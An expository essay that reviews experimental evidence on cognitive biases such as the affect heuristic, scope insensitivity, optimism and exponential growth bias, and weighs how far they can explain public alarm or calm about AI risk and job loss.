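Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both a technology's risks and its benefits by a single good or bad feeling about it. This would explain why people who rate a technology's risks as high tend to rate its benefits as low. In the real world, risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to prohibit things that are both dangerous and useless.

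If risk and benefit ratings come from a single feeling, disliking nuclear power would raise its perceived risk and lower its perceived benefit. But people might also get this result by calculation. For example, when asked about the risk of vaccines, they might subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane and colleagues used time pressure to separate these explanations, since calculation takes time and a feeling is immediate. They had 54 Australian students rate 23 technologies and activities, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating.

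The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The average was −0.45 for hurried students and −0.33 for the rest. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. When the researchers compared ratings of the same item across students, the inverse relationship was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it. The experiment adds some evidence that the link comes from a quick reaction, but 54 students are a small sample, and hurried people might also rely on simple rules that don't involve feeling.

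In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave 213 American students short texts about either the risks or the benefits of three technologies. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

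In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the text-based experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They reproduced the main result, except that reading about low benefits did not make people think a technology was riskier. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment. They also point out that the original researchers never showed that feelings produced the effect, and that people may be reasoning their way to it. For example, a reader might infer that a safe power station is more useful because accidents rarely interrupt its supply.

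By the standard used here, people make an error if information about risk alone changes their judgment of benefit. This standard can show that people's judgments of risk and benefit are not independent, but not how concerned people should be. For AI, the affect heuristic predicts errors in both directions. People who enjoy using a chatbot may underrate the chance of extinction, and people who resent AI companies may overrate it. Yudkowsky described the first error when he attributed his own early lack of anxiety about AI to the benefits he expected.

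The heuristic also implies that people will find it hard to see AI as both very useful and very dangerous. Yet the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a high chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050, and most of them expected AI to benefit the United States overall. For at least some people, then, a general liking for AI does not determine how risky they judge it to be.

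### Fear without regard to the odds

The classic evidence for probability neglect is *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one of its experiments, students said how much they would pay to avoid either a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock. The median offers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

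Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that the shock aroused emotion and the loss of money did not, and that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability. Once people picture the shock, they want to avoid it even when it is unlikely.

The standard is that people should pay much less to avoid a much less likely harm. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents. The $7 offer was about 70 times that amount. However, different students answered each version, so no individual priced both chances. The students also offered about five times too much to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, so emotion cannot be the only reason people pay too much to avoid small risks.

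The replication record is mixed. In another of the original experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with thousands of people and did not find the shift. It did not test the shock experiment, which is more relevant to fear. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides some support for the general idea. It found that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between equivalent losses of money.

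The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) applied the idea to public fear in *Probability Neglect*. He argued that when a danger such as terrorism arouses strong emotion, people fix on the worst case and demand protection, however unlikely it is. He also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students who faced a risk of 1 in 100,000 offered far less than ten times as much as those who faced 1 in a million, even when he described the cancer without gruesome detail. This suggests that people can be insensitive to small probabilities without strong emotion.

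Probability neglect is a theory of how people respond to a risk, and it does not imply that they overestimate its probability. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and still lie awake over it. Neglect requires that people find the outcome frightening, but Wiggins argues that extinction is too abstract to have much emotional effect.

Insensitivity to probability can also mean too little fear. Students offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing $20 when the chance of each was 1%, but less when it was 99%. People who feel the same about a 0.01% and a 10% chance of extinction may be too worried if the lower figure is right and not worried enough if the higher one is.

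The headline experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies proposed could test for probability neglect about AI itself. The results would suggest neglect if people who read that experts put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 became no more worried, and no more supportive of regulation, than people who read 1 in 10,000.

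## Laboratory evidence behind the charge of complacency: scope, optimism, normalcy and growth

Some people will pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as a 99% chance, and they may be just as unresponsive to the number of victims, which is called scope insensitivity. Writers who find the public too calm about AI cite it alongside optimism bias, normalcy bias and exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something becomes when it keeps multiplying.

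### Scope insensitivity: from birds to human extinction

In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Yudkowsky reports average answers of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on that image, which is the same however many birds die.

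The bird experiment has weaknesses. Its questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so people who noticed the percentages may have seen three similar, small losses. Exxon funded the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and the results cast doubt on the kind of survey that Exxon's opponents were using to price the damage. The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on such a survey for the state of Alaska, replied in a 1997 review that most studies find people offer to pay more for larger benefits.

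But people may offer more to reduce a larger risk and still offer too little. Yudkowsky describes a study by Carson and Robert Mitchell in which the risk from drinking water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people would pay to deal with it rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much for a risk 600 times as large. Many households could not afford a strictly proportional offer of about $2,300, but limited budgets do not explain an offer as low as $15.

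For AI risk, the important comparison is between a disaster that kills very many people and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this comparison with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most put them in that order, and the researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

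Parfit chose the difference between 80% and 100% because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and only extinction would end its future. The table shows how many participants agreed with him in each version of the question.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
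| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most participants disagreed with Parfit in the standard version, but this is not scope insensitivity. In a world of eight billion people, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion, so counting deaths supports their judgment that the first difference is greater. They did not count the people who might have lived later.

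Whether that omission is an error depends partly on ethics. Some philosophers think preventing future happy lives is a great loss, while others think it harms nobody. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, American participants were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. But the reminder roughly doubled agreement with Parfit in both countries, which suggests some people had not thought about the long term. Participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers had in mind.

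In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether scope insensitivity keeps extinction a low priority for people. They asked about extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In a survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%. The median participant thought the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's top priority. Another 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

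The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This question was meant to make the far greater scale of extinction obvious. It seems to have worked, because the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the other. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority over current problems, with averages of 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3. In another experiment, a short course in expected-value reasoning also left priorities unchanged, though it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

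If scope insensitivity were the main reason people give extinction low priority, the question about the city should have moved it up their lists. But the intervention was brief, and people may have other reasons for their priorities, such as wanting to help those who are suffering now. Participants did care about extinction. In the first survey, the median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing it, and believed it spends 2%.

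### Optimism bias and its statistical critics

The psychologist Neil Weinstein established the standard test of optimism bias in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events, such as owning a home, and lower for bad ones, such as developing a drinking problem. Any one student may have been right, but a group's chances cannot be better than its own average, so Weinstein concluded that the group was biased.

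Other researchers have reproduced this kind of result. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2020 replication of a related experiment that Weinstein published in 1984, although the effect was weaker. But Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, which reuses Weinstein's title, argued that the method makes unbiased people look optimistic. If they are right, replications that use the same method are little evidence of bias.

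Their point is easiest to see with a rare event. Suppose that 100 workers know exactly what will happen to them, and that three will lose their jobs to AI. Each compares their own chance of losing a job with the average worker's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The three who will lose their jobs choose +3. The other 97 face no risk, against an average of 3%, and choose a modest −1. The group's average answer is:

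(3 × 3 + 97 × −1) ÷ 100 = −0.88

A researcher using Weinstein's method would call this optimism, though nobody has made a mistake. The average could be zero only if the three unlucky workers answered about +32, but the scale stops at +3.

Real workers do not know their futures, but Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that a milder version of the problem arises whenever people have some useful information about their own risk, such as a family history of a disease. A wider scale does not fully remove the problem, because a small sample will often contain too few of the unlucky minority. People also tend to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are, which makes their estimates of their own risk look low.

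If the critique is right, people should also seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will not experience those either. Harris and colleagues found this pattern among 102 students in Cardiff. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students rated their own chances below average for bad events (−0.32) and also for good ones (−0.46), such as marrying a millionaire or winning national recognition. Their answers depended on how common they thought an event was, and its desirability made no detectable difference. For example, they seemed optimistic about being fired (−0.66), which they expected to happen to 22% of their peers, but not about being out of work for six months (0.04), which they expected to happen to 37%.

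The same researchers also tried a method that avoids the statistical problem. They showed 95 students the same diagrams of hospital beds, some of them contaminated with a deadly virus. Some students estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and others estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Students did not give themselves better odds than Sarah. This is good evidence against a general habit of wishful thinking, although an imaginary hospital stay may not arouse much hope or fear.

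*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), by Weinstein and three colleagues, argues that the criticism applies mainly to comparisons between a group and its own average, and is less damaging even there than it seems. Researchers can also look for optimism in other ways, such as by comparing a person's estimate with an objective measure of that person's risk.

*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes experiments in which participants estimate their chance of suffering a misfortune such as robbery, learn how common it is among people like them, and then estimate again. They change their estimates more when the news is good than when it is bad. Critics, including Harris and Hahn, argued that unbiased people could produce this pattern too. Garrett and Sharot replied by comparing 32 participants with a simulated reasoner that follows the rules of probability,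 and found that the participants departed further from those rules after bad news than after good news.

Later work gives their side some support. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* also found the asymmetry in real participants but not in simulated unbiased ones. Critics then reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, which would have suggested a statistical artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate that result. The evidence that people respond optimistically to news now looks stronger than the evidence for optimism from Weinstein's comparisons.

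The comparisons do produce the same pattern for a real threat to a whole society. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of about 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus. They were less optimistic about how ill it would make them, which they felt less able to control. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* also found optimism about infection and replicated the result in new samples. But Harris and Hahn's objection also applies here, and someone who stays at home really is less likely than average to catch a virus.

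These comparisons cannot explain calm about extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and nobody can believe they are more likely than others to survive it. People might still respond too weakly to bad news about AI, but the experiments on responses to bad news concern personal misfortunes, and nobody can tell participants the true frequency of AI catastrophes.

### Other people's jobs

Optimism bias applies better to job loss, because AI could take one worker's job and spare another's. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10% of workers surveyed in 2025 were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a fall in the number of workers in their industry. In a Philadelphia Fed survey, respondents similarly tended to agree that AI was affecting the job market as a whole, but only 27% of employed respondents agreed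 that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 47% disagreed.

These answers are consistent with each other, even though they look like optimism bias. If all 100 workers in an industry expect AI to eliminate ten of their jobs, and nobody knows which ten, each worker has a 10% chance of losing their job. All 100 can correctly expect layoffs and correctly believe that their own job is probably safe.

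Researchers would have to ask for probabilities to find a bias. If a representative sample of workers put the chance of losing their own job at 4% on average, but expected 10% of jobs in their industry to be lost, their answers could not all be right. The Boston Fed's figures do not allow this comparison, because concern is not a probability and a workforce can shrink without layoffs. Its respondents also seem to have considered their circumstances. Those in the industries with the most concern about their own jobs were also more worried about their industry, and only 2% of workers in educational services feared for their own jobs.

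General and personal expectations also cover different periods. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among those aged 65 and over, 63% expected this, and many of them will have retired long before the 20 years end.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. A poll of 1,250 employed adults in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) put job losses from AI at about 3% of workers. These two figures do not show that workers are too pessimistic, because the 3% covers past job losses, while the workers in the Gallup poll were worried about future ones. A poll of employed people also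 misses anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another.

### Normalcy bias and responses to warnings

The term "normalcy bias" comes from disaster research. In *The Continuity Principle*, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon (1994) used it for the tendency to underestimate how likely a disaster is or how much disruption it will cause. They paired it with an opposite, "abnormalcy bias", the tendency to underestimate how well victims will cope.

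Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who received warnings. In *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969), Thomas Drabek studied 278 families who had been warned about a flood in Denver in 1965. They typically reacted first with disbelief, whoever the warning came from. Many then tried to confirm it by contacting officials, calling relatives or going to look at the river. Checking did not always delay their escape, since some families left because the relatives they called invited them to come and stay. Survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack told federal investigators about similar behaviour, such as talking to colleagues and collecting belongings before heading for the stairs.

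Such studies show that people often respond slowly to warnings, but not why. A family that stays at home may assume that life will go on as usual, or it may distrust the source, remember false alarms, have no car or be waiting for a child to come home. If researchers infer normalcy bias from the delay and then use it to explain the delay, their reasoning is circular. No standard experiment seems to isolate normalcy bias from these other causes the way the Linda problem isolates the conjunction fallacy.

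The closest well-known experiment points to a different cause, the apparent calm of other people. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where participants were waiting. Yudkowsky reports that 75% of participants who were alone left to report it, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were working for the researchers, deliberately ignored it. An assumption that all was well should have slowed down solitary participants too, but most of them acted. Those who had company seem to have taken their companions' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

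Similarly, a train passenger who reads about the risk of extinction from AI and sees everyone else reading novels may conclude that the danger is small, without knowing that some of them are equally worried. But the participants could see the smoke and report it at once. Warnings about AI are harder to verify, and it is less clear what an individual should do about them.

Checking with others is also sensible when warnings are often wrong and acting on them is burdensome. To show that people respond too slowly, a critic would need to know how reliable the warnings are, and experts disagree about how reliable warnings of extinction from AI are.

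### Exponential growth bias

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that multiplied at a steady rate and asked them to continue it. In one version, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. At that rate it would reach about 22,000 after another five years. Someone who kept adding the last increase of 93 would predict 613. Often about two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

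The COVID-19 pandemic allowed psychologists to test whether this error affects opinions about a real danger. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, found that Americans tended to think of the virus as spreading by a constant number of cases. Participants taught to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more supportive of social distancing. Most claims that a bias explains attitudes to AI lack this kind of evidence that correcting the error changes the attitude.

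How much people underestimate exponential growth depends on how researchers present the problem. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) found that people underestimated growth less when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a percentage growth rate. When the researchers described the benefit of restrictions as time gained instead of cases avoided, the median participant judged it correctly.

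Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people dismiss scenarios in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves because they have no intuitive grasp of exponential growth, a failing known as exponential growth bias. They also blame the remoteness of the danger and people's avoidance of thoughts about death. The experiments they cite on exponential growth do not concern AI. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme at mobilising support, and jobs and children were the most effective. That result is useful to campaigners, but it cannot show whether any of the three causes was responsible.

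A direct test would give people a measure of AI progress and ask them to project it. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After ten doublings in five years, AI could complete tasks that take a person 1,024 hours. People who predicted 20 hours would have misunderstood the growth rate, but they would be wrong about AI only if the doubling continued. Epidemics slow down when a virus runs out of people to infect, and AI progress could slow down for lack of chips, electricity or data. Many people have also never seen figures on AI progress, so their low expectations may reflect missing information rather than bad extrapolation.

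People who underestimate AI's growth would also underestimate its benefits, as well as its dangers. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues only partly fits this prediction, because the public thought AI developments were less likely overall than the experts did, but thought loss of human control was more likely.

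## From laboratory effects to the attitudes of whole populations

Psychologists have shown that students misjudge lists of famous names and that many people underestimate the growth of an epidemic. A critic who uses such effects to explain a country's attitude to AI has to show that they carry over from a few hundred participants to millions of people who never took part.

Suppose that in an experiment with 400 students, half watch a ten-minute clip of robots attacking a city and half watch a clip about gardening. Everyone then rates their worry about AI, and the students who saw the robots score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) This effect is small. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who saw the robots would be the more worried of the two about 56% of the time.

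### What has to hold outside the laboratory

The clip can help explain a nation's worry only if other people react as the students did and the films they watch at home work like the clip. Enough people would also have to watch such films, and the effect would have to last without conversation or other messages undoing it.

Differences between people may matter less than critics of student samples suppose. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 cases in which researchers had run the same study on different groups of people. In the cases where they could express effects in standard deviations, they estimated that the true effect typically varied between groups by only 0.06, after allowing for chance. However, many of the groups were students or online volunteers, who may be more alike than the public is.

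Differences in material seem to matter much more. Holzmeister's team also found 11 cases in which researchers had randomly assigned people from one population to different experiments on the same hypothesis. The typical variation in these cases was 0.23. One of them, *Competition and moral behavior*, used 45 experimental designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

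If the effect of robot films averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.23 between designs, about one design in five would lower worry. One experiment with a single clip would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of films in general. The estimate of 0.23 is uncertain, since all 11 cases come from two papers and none concerns fear of a technology.

How long an effect lasts matters as much as its initial size. Suppose the effect of a film halves every week. Someone who watched two such films a year would be only about 0.01 standard deviations more worried on average. If they saw something equally frightening every week, and the effects added up, the average would be about 0.29 standard deviations. A short-lived effect can therefore matter if people are exposed to its cause often enough, which makes news coverage a better candidate explanation than films.

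Finally, participants in experiments usually see one message and answer alone. Outside the lab, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may hear a friend laugh at it or read that AI has helped design a drug. Discussion can correct errors, as it did in the Linda replication, but other people can also spread them, as the calm companions did in the smoke experiment.

### How much effects shrink

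The best evidence on how well published effects carry over to ordinary life comes from research on nudges. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, meant to influence behaviour without bans or payments. Many nudges draw on research about biases, and governments have tested them on millions of people.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with every eligible trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. One typical government nudge was a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The table combines the paper's main results with details from its working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

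| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people who received a given nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average rise in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The government effect was about a sixth of the academic one. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. A typical academic trial could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points, but not one of 2 points. If the true effect is 2 points, such a trial will reach statistical significance mainly when chance inflates the result. Researchers and journals favour significant results, so the published average is too high. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant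 result had only about a one-in-ten chance of being published.

Most of the remaining difference arose because the nudges differed. Academics more often approached people in person, for example, while governments relied more on letters and emails. So roughly five points of the seven-point gap probably came from inflated published effects, and about two came from different interventions. Someone who starts from an inflated published effect will overestimate its influence on the public even if the real effect carries over fully.

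Nudges are only an analogy for attitudes to AI, because it may be harder to get people to act than to change how they answer a survey. But effects also shrink when psychologists and economists repeat published experiments. Holzmeister and colleagues report that effects in several large replication projects averaged about half the size of the originals.

Some researchers think that the average nudge does even less than the government trials suggest. A 2022 meta-analysis combined hundreds of estimates and put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, or 0.11 using only the most precise estimate from each study. It also found strong evidence that the average effect is zero for nudges that give information, the kind most like a news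 story or a campaign message. A later review of 89 studies, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, came to a similar conclusion about trying to improve people's health by telling them how others behave.

An average near zero can include large effects in both directions. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) estimate that if publication bias is severe, the average effect in these data is 0.08, but 95% of effects lie within 1.00 of it. They suspect that much of this spread also comes from publication bias. Some nudges may work very well, but researchers can't yet say which ones or when.

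Specialists also overestimate these effects. According to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists predicted that the average nudge in a large exercise study would add 2.5 gym visits a week. It added about one every six weeks, so their prediction was 15 times too high. Forecasters in the DellaVigna and Linos study predicted that the government nudges would have an effect of 4 points, but the actual effect was 1.4. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median guess of 1.95. If specialists without that practical experience misjudge how strongly a psychological effect changes behaviour, commentators who use a bias to explain the attitudes of a whole country may make larger errors.

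### From a small shift to a national percentage

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. How much could an effect of 0.2 standard deviations change that figure?

In a simple model, concern follows a bell curve and people answer "very concerned" when their concern passes a threshold. For 38% of people to pass it, the threshold must be 0.31 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's concern then rose by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed there, the threshold would be 0.11 above the new average, and about 46% of people would pass it.

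That rise of 8 points assumes that the effect reaches everyone and never fades. If it reaches only a quarter of the population, the new figure is:

0.25 × 46% + 0.75 × 38% = 40%

The rise is now about 2 points, which is within the margin of error of most polls. If the effect is also half the published size, as in the replication projects, the rise is 1 point.

These calculations add to the present level of concern. Someone who blames films for existing alarm should subtract instead. If films have already raised everyone's concern by 0.2 standard deviations, about 31% of Americans would still be very concerned without them, so films would explain 7 of the 38 percentage points. If the critic believes the evidence warrants great concern in only 10% of people, films would need to have raised everyone's concern by about one standard deviation to explain the whole excess. That is five times the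 effect in the invented experiment.

The experiment cannot explain the other 31 points, because it measures only the difference between two groups. Suppose that the students who watched the gardening clip averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale of worry and the others averaged 5.2. The difference in what they watched accounts for the 0.2. The 5.0 may come from the news, distrust of AI companies or sound reasoning about the danger, but the experiment cannot show which, because both groups already had that level of worry when they arrived.

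For the same reason, a small difference between the groups does not prove that films have had little influence. If all the students grew up with the *Terminator* films, they may all have been more worried before the experiment began, and ten more minutes of film might add almost nothing. To measure the effect of a lifetime of films, researchers would need to compare people who have seen many of them with people who have seen few, and these people will probably differ in other ways too.

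### Rare events, described and experienced

A critic cannot use even a large and lasting effect without knowing its direction. In choices between gambles, people tend to act as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn about it from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. The table shows three of the six choices.

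| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or face a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or have a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or have an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The choice in the first row is the most like a decision about a disaster. Most students who read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid a rare large one, as people do when they buy insurance, but most of those who sampled took the risk.

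Many students who sampled did not know that the rare outcome existed. They typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time. On average across the choices, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed the gap, but at an average of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 in the Haifa experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and it almost vanished when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained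 when people's experience matched the true odds.

The finding that people give too much weight to rare events they learn about from descriptions may not show that the public is too alarmed about AI. It seems relevant because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity, so people can know about one only from descriptions. But the students in Haifa read exact odds, while the public hears estimates of extinction that range from well under 1% to above 10%, or no number at all. Wulff and colleagues treat choices with unknown probabilities as a separate problem.

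The gambles also differ from AI policy because they offered a safe option. Halting AI is hardly safe, since people might die whom new medicines would have saved. If people see a choice between two risks, they may not give the described catastrophe extra weight. "Weight" here means influence on a choice. The students who read that the chance was 10% presumably believed it, so the experiment cannot show that descriptions make people overestimate the probability of extinction.

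People also have some experience of AI, though not of an AI catastrophe. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years may conclude from about a thousand days without catastrophe that AI is safe, but that experience is weak evidence about more powerful future systems. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suggest that experience similarly divides doctors from parents over vaccines. Both may know that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, but the doctor has also seen many children receive it without harm.

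If the comparison holds, regular users of AI should be calmer than people who only read about it, even when both groups accept the same estimate of the danger. But many people have experienced smaller harms, such as fraud and job loss, or know someone who has. The research on rare events therefore gives no single prediction about whether the public will be too worried or too calm.

### Do researchers find bias too readily?

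Experience also matters in a long dispute about whether people are as biased as psychologists have claimed. In 1967, a review of 110 articles concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians. A few years later, Tversky and Kahneman began to publish experiments that suggested the opposite. Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed the methods used on both sides and think the conclusions may differ because the experiments changed. Earlier researchers often let participants learn by observing events, while those who followed Tversky and Kahneman mostly gave them written problems and no chance to learn.

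The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the best-known critic of the heuristics-and-biases programme that Tversky and Kahneman started. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) argues that researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic error where people make only random errors or none that anyone can verify. One of his examples is the apparent tendency to overestimate rare causes of death, which he too attributes to random error.

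In another example, most people think that the coin-toss sequence heads-heads-tails is more likely than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists called this a mistake, because each sequence has a probability of one in eight in any three tosses. But if someone tosses a coin four times, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in four of the 16 possible results, and heads-heads-heads in only three. The intuition that fails for three tosses is therefore correct for four, and in ordinary life people usually see more tosses than there are in the sequence they are thinking about.

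Gigerenzer makes a similar point about framing, which means describing the same fact in different ways. An expert who mentions a 10% chance of extinction and one who mentions a 90% chance of survival have given the same estimate. Yet a listener may reasonably infer that the first expert is more worried, and become more worried too. A researcher who assumes that the two statements carry the same information would record the listener's reaction as a bias.

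Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects to inferring the causes of social problems from laboratory errors. He cites a philosopher who speculated that the error in the Linda problem might distort people's estimates of the chance of nuclear reactor failures. He also cites a Deutsche Bank research article that listed 17 cognitive biases as possible causes of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017, the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own conduct before the crisis. In neither case did the experimental errors show what had happened in society.

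Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms in 1996. They rejected the claim that biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. People who misjudged the list of famous names, for instance, were estimating a frequency. Kahneman and Tversky also said they had never thought people were generally irrational. They studied errors for the same reason scientists study optical illusions, to learn how a system normally works.

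In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that Kahneman and Tversky had oversimplified his view of frequencies. His larger complaint was that their standards of correctness were too narrow and their heuristics so vague that they could explain "everything and nothing". The charge of vagueness applies well to the debate about AI, in which writers have used availability to explain both alarm and calm. It is a weaker objection to experiments that measure what people can recall and then predict their errors from it.

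Other defenders of the programme, including Thomas Gilovich and Dale Griffin, point out that presenting probabilities as frequencies sometimes improves judgment, sometimes worsens it and often makes no difference. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's nudge unit, thinks the disagreement between the two sides is exaggerated, since Gigerenzer's own research shows that even professionals can badly misunderstand statistics.

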